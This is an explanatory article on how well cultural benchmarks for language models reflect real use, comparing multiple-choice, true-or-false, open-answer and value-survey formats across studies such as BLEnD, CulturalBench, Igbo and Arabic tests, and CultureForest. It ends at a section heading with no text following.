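# Ecological validity of cultural benchmarks: how language models do on cultural tasks in conversation, images, web agents and regional settings

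## What is ecological validity, and how is cultural competence usually tested?

Cultural benchmarks test how well AI language models handle the customs, objects and norms of different societies. Most are static tests, meaning fixed sets of single text questions with a fixed answer key. But people also use the models to hold conversations, interpret photographs and shop. Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the use its score is supposed to predict.

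Many people in China believe that a clock is an unlucky gift. A quiz can test whether a model knows this by asking which of four gifts brings bad luck in China: a clock, a blanket, a box of tea or a toy. The belief also matters when a shopper who doesn't know about it asks a model for a gift for a friend in China who has just had a baby. The request doesn't mention luck, so the model has to notice that the word "China" matters, recall the belief and avoid any clocks on the page. Some shopping tasks in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) use roughly this situation. The word "China" is a local cue, a detail in the user's words, an image or a web page that shows which cultural setting applies. A model could answer the quiz question correctly and still buy the clock, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens because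 the quiz score alone doesn't show it.

### Brunswik's term and what became of it

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined "ecological validity" in the 1940s for a narrower idea, the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the property of the world it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates this with an observer who judges another person's age. If grey hair correlates strongly with age in some population, it has high ecological validity as a cue to age, even if the observer ignores it. Brunswik called the separate correlation between the cue and the observer's guesses "cue utilization".

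Brunswik's distinction applies to the gift request. A delivery address in Shanghai is a valid cue because it is a good guide to which beliefs about gifts apply, but a model may still not use it.

Hardly anyone now uses the term this way. In *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) say that later writers confused it with another of Brunswik's ideas, representative design. Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample tasks and situations from a setting named in advance, as carefully as they already sampled people from the population they wanted to describe. Through this confusion, "ecological validity" came to mean that an experiment resembles the "real world" and that its results apply there. Holleman and colleagues object that this version has no agreed definition or measure, so critics can use it against almost any experiment. They advise researchers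 to name the setting. For example, an unfamiliar laboratory room is a good place to study how small children react to strange surroundings, but a poor place to study how they behave at home.

AI evaluators use the looser meaning, and the same advice applies to them. A quiz question about Chinese gifts is close to real use for a service that answers travellers' questions, but far from it for a shopping assistant. Any claim that a benchmark lacks ecological validity should therefore specify the use.

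Construct validity is a broader notion than ecological validity. A construct is a quality that can't be measured directly the way height can, such as cultural competence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. One traditional check, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, looks at correlations between tests. Across models, scores on two cultural quizzes should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on, say, a mathematics exam. If all three rise and fall together, the quizzes may be measuring little more than general ability.

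Bean and colleagues treat ecological validity as one of several things to examine when judging construct validity, but a test can still be strong on one and weak on the other. For example, a quiz may measure cultural knowledge very well but predict little about how an agent shops. A realistic shopping task may also reveal little about culture if the agent fails because it can't use the search box. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, links the two more closely, arguing that realism is part of what a cultural test measures. That seems right for claims about behaviour, but a plain question may be enough to test which facts a model can recall.

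Realistic tasks are rare in language-model benchmarks generally. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Cultural knowledge consists of facts about a group's customs, objects and norms that a model can recall or recognise. Cultural competence is acting suitably in a cultural setting, which requires noticing that a norm applies and then using it. Writers on AI often use these two terms, and several others, interchangeably. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish them with a three-level taxonomy. They base it on three established accounts of human skill in communicating across cultures, leaving out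 motives and attitudes, which they consider specific to people, and keeping the behaviour that shows up in text.

Their running example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Cultural awareness, the lowest level, means having accurate information, such as that Japanese workplaces value formality. Cultural sensitivity concerns how the model frames that information. If the model presents formality as a rule for every office and every generation, it is stereotyping. Cultural competence, as they define it, means adapting during the conversation, so that the model revises its advice if the user adds, for example, that the colleague is also an old friend.

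This taxonomy places most existing benchmarks at the bottom level. Nejadgholi and colleagues count everyday-knowledge quizzes as tests of awareness, and hold that only simulated conversations of several turns, or studies with real users, can test competence. The gift request would not meet that standard, since the shopper writes only once. The wider sense of competence, acting suitably on a norm that nobody has pointed out, covers both single requests and longer conversations. Nejadgholi and colleagues discuss a similar idea, metacognition, which they define as working out which norms matter in a situation and asking for missing information before answering. They describe it as understudied.

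The taxonomy proposes terminology and includes no experiment, so it does not establish that a model strong in awareness will be weak in competence. Nejadgholi and colleagues say that the levels overlap. They also note that the human frameworks were developed around expatriates, students and workplaces, and so describe culture from an outsider's perspective. A Japanese user asking about a Japanese colleague is an insider. The taxonomy does give a reason not to treat a quiz score as a measure of conduct. *A Charter for Cultural AI Evaluation* criticizes evaluators for routinely doing so.

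### The main static tests

Everyday-knowledge quizzes cover parts of life that encyclopedias tend to leave out. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests, in 13 languages, what models know about daily habits in 16 countries and regions, including West Java, North Korea and northern Nigeria. Native annotators wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, which the team reduced to 500 templates. Five people from each place normally answered each question, and their votes became the answer key. When asked "What is a common school cafeteria food in your country?", four South Korean annotators named kimchi and three named rice.

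BLEnD has a short-answer version, in which a reply counts as correct if it contains any answer the annotators gave, and a multiple-choice version, which Myung and colleagues released in English only. Each multiple-choice question pairs the most popular local answer with three wrong ones, taken where possible from answers given in other countries. A question about street food in Mexico could offer tacos, hot dogs, doner kebab and stir-fried rice cakes, the favourites in Mexico, the United States, Azerbaijan and South Korea. Annotators agreed moderately, with the most popular answer getting an average of 3.16 votes out of five. The answer key lists what is common in a place, though many people there do something else.

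Developers often machine-translate MMLU, an English multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law, to compare models across languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much of the exam depends on Western knowledge and to provide a better version in 42 languages. Their annotators reviewed 2,850 of the questions and judged that 28% required cultural, geographic or dialect knowledge. Of the culture labels they assigned, 86.5% were Western. Of the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

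One of the sample items is about the key difference between US expansion before and after 1865, and it remains a question about American history when translated into Yoruba or Sinhala. A high score on the Sinhala version shows that a model can read Sinhala and knows a good deal of what American colleges teach, but it shows almost nothing about the model's knowledge of Sri Lanka. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results on culturally sensitive and neutral questions separately. Among the 14 models they tested in 2024, the neutral questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes compared with the ranking on a mixed sample, while the sensitive questions produced 5.7.

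Value surveys differ from both because they have no right answers. Researchers give a model questions written for people and compare its replies with those of a national sample to measure whose values the replies resemble. The usual source is the World Values Survey, which has polled people around the world since 1981. One of its questions asks respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how important God is in their life. Models tend to decline such personal questions, so *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) makes them more general, for instance by changing "your life" to "human life". *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) reports a study that put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B to test whether naming a country in the prompt moves the answers closer to those of its people.

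*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) summarizes earlier survey studies, which repeatedly found that models answer like Americans or other Westerners, even in other languages. It also warns that forced choices can differ from what a model writes freely. Libovický shows that results can also depend on how the model's next word is chosen. He measured the distance between a model's answers and a country's average answers as a mean squared difference, with every scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. By that measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran, the most distant pair among his six countries, are 0.069 apart. When Libovický had Mistral 7B reason before each answer and sampled its replies at random many times, it came within 0.022 of the American averages, much like another Western country. When he had it take the most probable next word at every step, the distance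 was 0.188, more than twice that between Germany and Iran. His four models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, so the effect may differ in size for current systems.

Even a stable survey result would not be evidence that a model has cultural knowledge or competence. A model could reproduce average German opinion on every item and still be unable to write an appropriate letter to a German landlord.

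### Comparing a quiz with a task

Bagheri Nezhad reports that critics call much of this testing "trivia-centered", and evaluators have begun to build tests that more closely resemble real use. An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as clicking on web pages or editing files. A simulated user is a model that plays the human side of a test conversation. It can, for example, mention a religious restriction only after the tested model has given its first advice. Free-form behaviour has no answer key, so many of these tests use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

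Suppose a model scores 90% on a quiz about holidays in sixteen countries and 55% in simulated conversations about forms of address in Sundanese, a language of West Java. The two tests differ in both content and format, so we can't tell from the scores which difference caused the gap, or whether the quiz overstated the model's competence. The model may simply know less about Sundanese than about holidays, in which case it would also have scored low on a quiz about Sundanese forms of address.

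A matched comparison keeps the cultural content the same and changes only the format or setting. For example, an evaluator might write a quiz question and a task for each of 100 norms and give both to the same model. If the model answers 90 of the questions correctly but handles only 60 of those 90 norms properly in the tasks, the other 30 make up the knowledge-application gap, in which the model had the fact but did not use it. The ten norms it missed in the quiz should be counted separately, because the model may fail those tasks simply from not knowing the norm. For benchmarks in general, Bean and colleagues similarly recommend directly testing any background knowledge that a task requires but is not meant to measure, and adjusting the score accordingly. Qiu and colleagues came close to a matched comparison when they gave the same requests to models as chatbots and as web agents.

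Matching tasks closely is difficult. BLEnD's two formats came from the same templates, and the 2023 and 2024 models that Myung and colleagues tested did better on multiple choice than on short answers. But the team had dropped questions on which a country's annotators all disagreed from the multiple-choice version, and they attributed the improvement to the remaining questions being better defined. The ordering of countries barely changed, and average scores in the two English formats correlated at 0.98. A task can also introduce difficulties unrelated to culture, such as a confusing website, so a careful design includes tasks on the same site that involve no local norm.

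Guessing needs attention as well, since formats differ in how much of it they reward. A chance-corrected score puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance puts blind guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. If a model scores 90% on questions with four options, where chance is 25%, its corrected score is (0.90 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 87%. If it scores 75% on yes/no questions, where chance is 50%, its corrected score is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 50%. The correction widens the gap between the two scores from 15 points to about 37. For free-text answers, chance is close to zero, so the correction changes almost nothing.

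The formula assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge is equally likely to choose any of the options. That assumption can fail when the wrong answers come from other countries. A model with no knowledge of Mexican street food may still identify two of the four dishes as Korean and Azerbaijani and rule them out. It then guesses between the remaining two, and on a test of such questions a score of 90% would be corrected to 80%.

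## What does a multiple-choice score leave out?

### Culture as trivia

*Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the "trivia-centered paradigm" of cultural testing. Evaluators reduce a culture to isolated facts, turn each fact into a multiple-choice or short-answer question, and treat the score as a measure of how well a model serves people from that culture. Many cultural mistakes never come up in such a test. In Korea, for example, a work email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. A model that leaves it out has made a cultural mistake in a task that evaluators usually count as culturally neutral.

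Oh and colleagues also object to the fixed answer key, because it allows only one correct answer and a model loses marks for a different reply that is equally normal in the place concerned. Accuracy scores can also hide repetition, since each answer might be acceptable on its own. Myung and colleagues noticed models naming seblak, a spicy dish of boiled crackers, again and again in answers about West Java.

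In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) question whether a list of facts can represent a culture at all. They draw on sociocultural linguistics, which treats culture as something people create through interaction. Someone from the American Midwest who asks for a "pop" rather than a "soda" shows where they come from by using the word, whereas the statement "Midwesterners say pop" only describes the habit and may still be repeated after the habit has died out. Zhou and colleagues conclude that datasets compiled from online talk about cultures mostly contain stereotypes. They add that the same behaviour can mean different things in different settings. Asian American high-school students may put on a "foreign" way of speaking to help their immigrant parents follow, or to mock a classmate. A quiz question usually describes too little of the setting to test whether a model can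 tell these uses apart.

This argument applies most strongly to facts gathered from the web, but it also applies to some extent to questions that local people write. The instructions for CulturalBench, a quiz described below, asked contributors what makes their culture so different from mainstream US culture. This works well for collecting surprising facts, but it favours the customs that foreigners already talk about.

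Oh and colleagues accept that knowing cultural facts matters, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that much current work should aim for localization, meaning suitable behaviour in one named application for one named audience. For example, a shopping agent that must respect religious dietary laws needs to know what those laws are, and a quiz can test that. A program can mark tens of thousands of quiz answers at almost no cost, and another team can put the same questions to next year's model. A quiz is also good at finding missing knowledge, because a model that can't pick the right answer from a list probably doesn't know it. A right answer is weaker evidence of knowledge because a model can reach it in several ways.

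### How the options help

One CulturalBench question asks how South Africans like to relax in both summer and winter. The options are going for a braai, hosting a backyard barbecue, heading to a beach bonfire and camping. The answer is the braai, a South African barbecue.

A model can choose the right answer by elimination. On a question about Mexican street food, for example, it can rule out "backyard barbecue" because it sounds American. CulturalBench lends itself to this strategy because its instructions describe wrong answers as ones that would fit another culture better, such as that of the United States.

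A model can also pick the right option by association. The word "braai" appears mostly in texts about South Africa, so a model could choose it for that reason alone, without knowing what happens at a braai or even reading the question. Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this shortcut in *CulturalBench* with an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For each question, they ignored the question itself and chose whichever of the four options was closest to the name of the country. This was right 40.4% of the time, against 25% for blind guessing, which is about 21% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

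Answer options can also help a model recognise an answer it couldn't recall. In that case the model does have some knowledge, like the many people who can't remember an actor's name but would pick it out of a list. Whether recognition is enough depends on the use. A shopping page shows the products, so an agent only has to recognise that a clock is a bad gift, but a model asked to help with an apology has to recall suitable phrases without a list.

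### Four true-or-false questions instead of one choice

CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. Local people wrote the questions with an AI assistant. Five others from the same place checked each question, and Chiu and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. They then prepared the same content in two formats so that the formats could be compared directly.

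The easy version is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. For the hard version, Chiu and colleagues turned each question into four true-or-false questions, one per option. A model gets credit only if it answers all four correctly, which random guessing would achieve (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time.

All 29 models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the difference between the formats is still informative. OpenAI's o1 did best on both versions, with 89.6% on the easy one and 61.4% on the hard one. GPT-4o fell from 88.8% to 60.5%. The hard version's lower chance level doesn't explain the drop, since o1 scores 86% and 59% after correcting for chance, which is still a gap of about 27 points.

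Some of the drop comes from having to judge all four options correctly. If a model judged each option correctly 88.5% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, it would get all four right on only 61% of questions, which is o1's score. That 88.5% is less impressive than it looks, because most questions have one true option and three false ones, so always answering "false" would be right on three of the four.

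The two versions also require different judgments. With four options, a model only has to decide that chopsticks are a more typical Chinese utensil than the alternatives, but when it sees "spoon" alone, it has to decide whether spoons are common enough to count. On the hard version, models averaged 20.9% on the 142 questions with more than one correct answer and 49.6% on the rest, while people's scores on the two groups differed by only 6.1 points. This supports the complaint about single answers, since a model that always answers "chopsticks" will do well on most quizzes and still give a narrow picture of Chinese meals.

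Chiu and colleagues report a human score of 92.4% for both versions, probably taken from the checking stage, in which people saw all four options together and could tick several. If so, nobody measured how well people do when they see each option alone, and the reported gap between humans and models on the hard version may be too large. Filtering out questions on which local people disagreed also raised the human score.

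The choice of format can hide missing knowledge. On the easy version, GPT-4o scored about the same on North America (86.0%) as on the Middle East (86.6%). On the hard version, it scored 71.9% on North America and 49.1% on the Middle East. The easy version alone would not have revealed this gap, though the regional samples are small and o1 showed no such difference. Language mattered less. When volunteers translated the questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong into Chinese, GPT-4o's score fell by 2.7 points on the easy version and 5.4 on the hard one.

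The order of the models changed as well, though not at the very top. The two rankings correlate at about 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. DeepSeek V3 fell from 7th place to 22nd, while Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 27th to 14th. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, built on the same base model as V3, was only 2.6 points ahead of V3 on the easy version but 18.5 points ahead on the hard one. Chiu and colleagues limited most models to one or two tokens of output, about a word, but exempted the reasoning models. R1's chance to think before answering may therefore explain much of the difference between the two models, and V3 probably didn't fall because it lacked knowledge.

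### Choosing an answer and explaining it

True-or-false questions still show the model the answer. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) removed the answer in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* Native speakers of Igbo, which roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak, wrote and checked 296 questions about their customs, in English and Igbo, on subjects from food and proverbs to funerals. One question is how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options represent specific mistakes, such as a Western assumption, a Yoruba or Hausa custom, or a general African stereotype. The open version has no options and requires an explanation in two to four sentences.

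The team tested eight models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, in three settings: entirely in English, with English instructions and an Igbo question, and entirely in Igbo. A program marked the multiple-choice answers. One expert linguist, a native speaker, marked the open answers to a sample of 59 questions. The sample produced 1,416 answers across all models and settings, of which the linguist scored 1,415 without knowing which model had written them.

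Each answer received four scores from 0 to 2, for factual accuracy, depth, language quality and suitability to the context. On accuracy, 2 meant completely accurate and culturally specific, 1 meant partly accurate or superficial, and 0 meant wrong, invented or blank. The marker had instructions to give the lower score when in doubt.

On these 59 questions, across the three language settings, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully accurate explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model at explaining, chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully accurate explanation 26.0% of the time. None of the other six exceeded 4.5% on explanations. In the table, the multiple-choice columns cover all 296 questions, and the open-answer columns give averages over the sample in all three language settings.

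| Model | Multiple choice, English | Multiple choice, Igbo | Open answers: accuracy (0–2) | Open answers: language (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 98.1% | 0.531 | 1.994 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 91.1% | 0.062 | 2.000 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 74.4% | 0.102 | 1.740 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 46.1% | 0.062 | 1.932 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.6% | 0.074 | 1.938 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 64.8% | 0.006 | 0.689 |
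| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 51.5% | 0.034 | 0.803 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 73.0% | 28.7% | 0.040 | 1.351 |

GPT-OSS 20B's multiple-choice scores are misleading because its reasoning often used up the space allowed for the answer, and Uzor and colleagues counted the resulting blank answers as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time.

Strict marking of partly accurate answers explains little of the 85-point gap. GPT-4o mini gave 177 open answers, and its average score of 0.062 works out at four fully accurate answers, three partly accurate ones and 170 zeros. Counting the partly accurate answers as successes raises its success rate from 2.3% to 4.0%. The same change adds two successes for Gemini, bringing its rate to 27%.

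The gap could still depend on the marker, since only one linguist scored the answers. Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' answers, and its scores were much higher, with an average accuracy of 0.574 against the linguist's 0.054. It gave GPT-4o mini an average of 0.672 out of 2, so at most 34% of that model's answers can have earned full marks, which is still far below 87.0%. If partial credit counts, though, up to 67% could have earned something, and the gap could shrink to about 20 points.

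There are reasons to doubt both markers. Gemini explained only about a quarter of these questions correctly, so it can't be relied on to recognise a false claim about Igbo custom. Its scores agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality but hardly at all on accuracy. The linguist gave accuracy and depth the same mark in all 1,415 answers. Uzor and colleagues argue that a wrong explanation can't be rich, which accounts for the zeros. But a two-sentence answer can easily be accurate and thin, and should then have received 2 for accuracy and 1 for depth. The linguist may have required depth before giving full marks for accuracy. Having a second native speaker mark the same answers would settle this, and Uzor and colleagues plan a study with two markers.

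Weak writing in Igbo doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's low accuracy, because the model received full marks for language on every answer. It gave only four fully accurate answers in total. Even if all four were in English, its success rate in English would be 4 out of 59, or 7%, compared with 98.2% on multiple-choice questions in English. Gemini was more accurate in Igbo than in English, averaging 0.780 when everything was in Igbo and 0.237 when everything was in English. The two smallest Llama models often repeated the same words over and over in Igbo. But one of them, Llama 3 8B Lite, didn't have this problem in English and still averaged only 0.017 for accuracy there.

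The questions may account for some of the gap. One published example is about "which of the following criteria" defines a good death in traditional Igbo belief. With the options removed, the model has to guess what sort of answer is expected. The multiple-choice version also looks too easy. Seven of the eight models scored above 96% in English, including two small ones that could explain almost nothing. One proverb means that the extended family comes before the nuclear family when people share resources. One wrong option is to give equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a model could reject without having seen the proverb before. Uzor and colleagues don't report a test like the one on CulturalBench, in which a program was given the options but not the question, so it isn't clear how many questions a model could answer correctly from the options alone.

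Two smaller experiments in the same study also suggest that the multiple-choice scores depend on more than knowledge. Shuffling the options significantly lowered the scores of four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini. The team also told the models to answer as someone from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states with different dialects, and accuracy differed between the states by at most 0.6 points. This result is weak evidence about whether the models can distinguish the two states, because the correct option was the same for both.

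Gemini came first in both formats. The order below it changed, with GPT-4o mini dropping from second place to joint fourth on accuracy, but those models are only a handful of answers apart, too few to rank them reliably. It is safer to conclude that multiple-choice scores greatly overstated these models' ability to explain Igbo customs, though by how much depends on who marks the explanations. The study also did not test whether the models would follow these customs in a task, which is different from explaining them.

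### Arabic questions without their options

*Beyond MCQ* (Bhatti and Alam, 2025) takes its questions from an existing quiz on the culture of 22 Arab countries, which has 2,000 test items in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. Bhatti and Alam used GPT-4.1 to turn the items into open-ended questions with short reference answers, leaving out those that made no sense without their options. They also used it to translate both the multiple-choice and open-ended versions into English and into Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi Arabic. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and six smaller open models.

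The ranking of the six open models changed when the answer options were removed. With options, NileChat-3B, a small model built for Arabic, came first, averaging 65.4% across the six language varieties, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B came fourth with 60.9%. Without options, Qwen2.5-7B came first and NileChat-3B third. Bhatti and Alam conclude that models built for Arabic do well on multiple choice but struggle with open questions.

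That conclusion rests on a weak measure. The models' open answers were scored on how closely their wording or meaning resembled a reference answer. On the main measure, BERTScore, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.53 and NileChat-3B 0.49. But GPT-5's BERTScore in Modern Standard Arabic was only 0.02 higher than Qwen2.5-7B's, although GPT-5 was almost 18 points ahead on multiple choice. Since BERTScore barely separates those two models, the 0.04 gap between Qwen2.5-7B and NileChat-3B is weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B gives better answers.

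BERTScore also rewards answers that look like the reference. Further training on the quiz's own questions and answers raised the average BERTScore of another Arabic model, ALLaM-7B, from 0.48 to 0.72, but GPT-4.1's average rating of its answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose only from 4.94 to 5.87. Training the model to reason step by step then raised the average rating slightly, to 6.01, while BERTScore fell to 0.67. Bhatti and Alam found many answers with low BERTScores that were brief and that GPT-4.1 judged correct, but that shared few words with the longer references. Qwen2.5-7B may therefore have come first because of the style of its answers. Subtracting a BERTScore from a multiple-choice percentage also doesn't measure how much the options helped, because the two scores are on different scales.

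On multiple-choice questions about Arab culture, before any extra training, the six open models averaged 64.3% in English, 61.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and between 57.0% (Maghrebi) and 59.0% (Gulf) in the dialects. Much of the gap between English and Modern Standard Arabic comes from Falcon3-10B, which scored 66.5% in English and only 46.1% in Modern Standard Arabic. It evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but handled the Arabic poorly, so a low score on an Arabic quiz doesn't always mean a model lacks cultural knowledge.

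The two OpenAI models did not score consistently lower in dialects than in Modern Standard Arabic. GPT-4.1 scored 77.4% in Modern Standard Arabic and 80.2% in Maghrebi, while GPT-5 scored 79.6% and 77.7%. GPT-4.1 had written the dialect versions itself, which may have helped it. Bhatti and Alam ran all these tests before native speakers corrected the translations, so the wording may differ from what speakers of each dialect would use.

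On open questions, the size of the dialect gap depends on the measure. The open models' average BERTScore is almost the same in Modern Standard Arabic (0.49) as in each dialect (0.47). The judge scored only ALLaM-7B, and the drop was larger, from 5.50 in Modern Standard Arabic to between 4.80 and 4.97 in the dialects. On multiple choice, ALLaM-7B lost at most three points out of 67. The larger drop on open questions is consistent with the idea that answer options partly make up for weak dialect skills, but the evidence comes from one model and one judge.

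### When the closed format makes a model look worse

The answer options mostly help the model in these studies of knowledge, but they can work against it in surveys of values, which have no right answers. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared forced choices with less constrained answers to questions from the World Values Survey and from Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions, a scheme that rates countries on traits such as individualism. The models' answers matched the target cultures more closely when the models did not have to pick from a list. Changing the order of the choices also led to inconsistent answers.

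Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, also find serious limitations in survey-based tests. They examined whether a model's match with a culture holds when the test design changes, whether a match on a few issues predicts a match on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. According to Oh and colleagues, one of these limitations is that irrelevant changes to a prompt's style moved the answers as much as naming a culture did.

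The two sets of results are compatible because the formats measure different things. A knowledge quiz includes the correct answer among its options, while a survey's options may include nothing close to what the model would otherwise have written. A forced choice can therefore overstate a model's knowledge of a country and understate how closely its writing reflects that country's values.

Open answers to value questions may also better predict what models do. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* presents DOVE, a method that identifies values such as duty or personal ambition in ordinary writing and compares how often they appear in texts by people and by models. Across 12 models and four cultures, DOVE predicted culturally related behaviour more accurately than existing methods.

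## Do models lack cultural knowledge, or fail to use it?

A shopping agent that buys a clock for a friend in China may never have learned that clocks are unlucky gifts there, or it may have learned this but failed to apply it when choosing a product. Developers can fill a gap in knowledge with more training data or a web search. If the model already has the knowledge but doesn't use it, more facts won't help, and developers need to change how they train or prompt it. The same question arises when a model can describe a dish from its name but fails to recognise it in a photograph, or when a web agent follows a norm only after a prompt tells it to look for one.

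Researchers often call the use of cultural knowledge "cultural reasoning". *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) defines it as the ability to choose and justify an interpretation or action that depends on a particular culture's norms.

### Three norms behind each question

*CultureForest* (June 2026) is a benchmark meant to measure cultural knowledge and its use separately. It has 5,378 questions about 53 countries and regions, and each question rests on three norms from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs. In one question, a young man at an engagement party in Kabul wants to greet his female cousin with a gesture. The norms are to use the right hand, to avoid touching someone of the opposite sex in front of people one doesn't know well, and never to wink at the opposite sex. In each wrong option he breaks exactly one of these norms, by offering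 his left hand, touching her shoulder or winking. In the right option he places his right hand on his chest and keeps his distance.

The questions come in three versions. The easy version is multiple choice. In the medium version, the model must correctly judge each of the four options true or false, as in the hard version of CulturalBench. The hard version has no options, so the model writes its own advice.

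| Model | Easy (accuracy) | Medium (accuracy) | Hard (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 50.6% | 57.1 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 94.8% | 51.4% | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.6% | 52.2% | 56.4 |
| o3 | 91.5% | 50.6% | 59.9 |

GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 19 models on the medium version. After correcting for chance, it scores about 90% on the easy version and 50% on the medium one, so guessing doesn't explain the drop. As on CulturalBench, much of the drop occurs because models must judge all four options correctly. A model that judged single options with 85% accuracy would score only about 52%.

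The hard score is more difficult to interpret. A small model trained for the purpose judges whether each answer satisfies, violates or is neutral towards each norm, which for strict norms earns 1, −1 or −0.5 points. GPT-5.2's answers satisfied strict norms 66.0% of the time, violated them 0.5% and were neutral 33.5%. Neutral verdicts account for more than 96% of the points it lost. The benchmark's creators see this as excessive caution, but an answer also counts as neutral if it contains no evidence either way. Someone could sensibly advise the young man in Kabul to put his hand on his chest and keep his distance without adding that he shouldn't wink. The hard scores are therefore weak evidence that models give bad advice.

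### Splitting success into knowledge and use

To test a model's knowledge of each norm, the team had GPT-4.1 write a statement contradicting it. A model passes on a norm if it labels the original statement true and the contradiction false. This catches models that tend to agree with everything, because a model that always answers "true" fails on every norm.

K is the share of a question's three norms on which the model passes, so it can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The overall chance of a correct answer is then

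P(correct) = Σ P(K = k) · P(correct | K = k)

The first term, P(K = k), is the share of questions on which the model knows that fraction of the norms. The second, P(correct | K = k), is its accuracy on those questions. Multiplying the two for each value of k and adding the results gives the overall accuracy. With invented figures for a single model, the sum looks like this:

| Norms known | Share of questions | Accuracy on them | Contribution |
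|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | 25% | 48% | 12% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **52%** |

This model fails on 48% of the questions, and half of those failures are on questions where its knowledge covers all three norms. If its developers added every missing norm, and it used the new norms as well as the old ones, its accuracy would rise only to 60%.

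*CultureForest* merges the four rows into two groups, "with knowledge" (two or three norms) and "without knowledge" (one or none). In the invented example, accuracy would be about 56% with knowledge and 27% without. In the real experiment, every leading model was more accurate on the medium version with knowledge than without it. But GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of these models even though its knowledge covered the smallest share of the norms, so something besides knowledge affects the scores. In the Qwen3.5 family, the models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters were about as accurate without knowledge as with it, and a clear difference appeared only at 4 billion and above.

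The team then put the three norms into the prompt. Every model improved, but the leading models gained similar amounts and kept their ranking. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the gains grew with size and then levelled off. The team concludes that the main bottleneck shifts from having the knowledge to using it. Letting a model reason at length before answering is not an easy remedy, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52.8% on the medium version without such reasoning and 49.3% with it.

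*Robustness of Cultural Norm Reasoning Under Language and Context Perturbations* measures how supplying a norm affects the accuracy of 12 models from Cohere, Alibaba and Google. It uses scenarios from NormAd, a benchmark on adherence to cultural norms, and keeps each scenario fixed while changing the information supplied with it. Describing the relevant norm raised accuracy by 17.8 points compared with naming only the country. Adding a rule that didn't apply to the scenario lowered accuracy by 24.5 points. Irrelevant norms evidently mislead models, so a system that looks up local customs and adds them to the prompt could make answers less accurate if it picks the wrong ones.

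If a model does better when the prompt supplies cultural norms, that doesn't prove it lacked them. Supplying a norm also strongly hints that it matters to the question, and the hint alone could help a model that already had this knowledge. One way to separate the effect of the hint from that of the information would be to supply norms only on questions where the model had already passed all three checks. Any improvement would then come mainly from the hint.

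### Errors in the knowledge check

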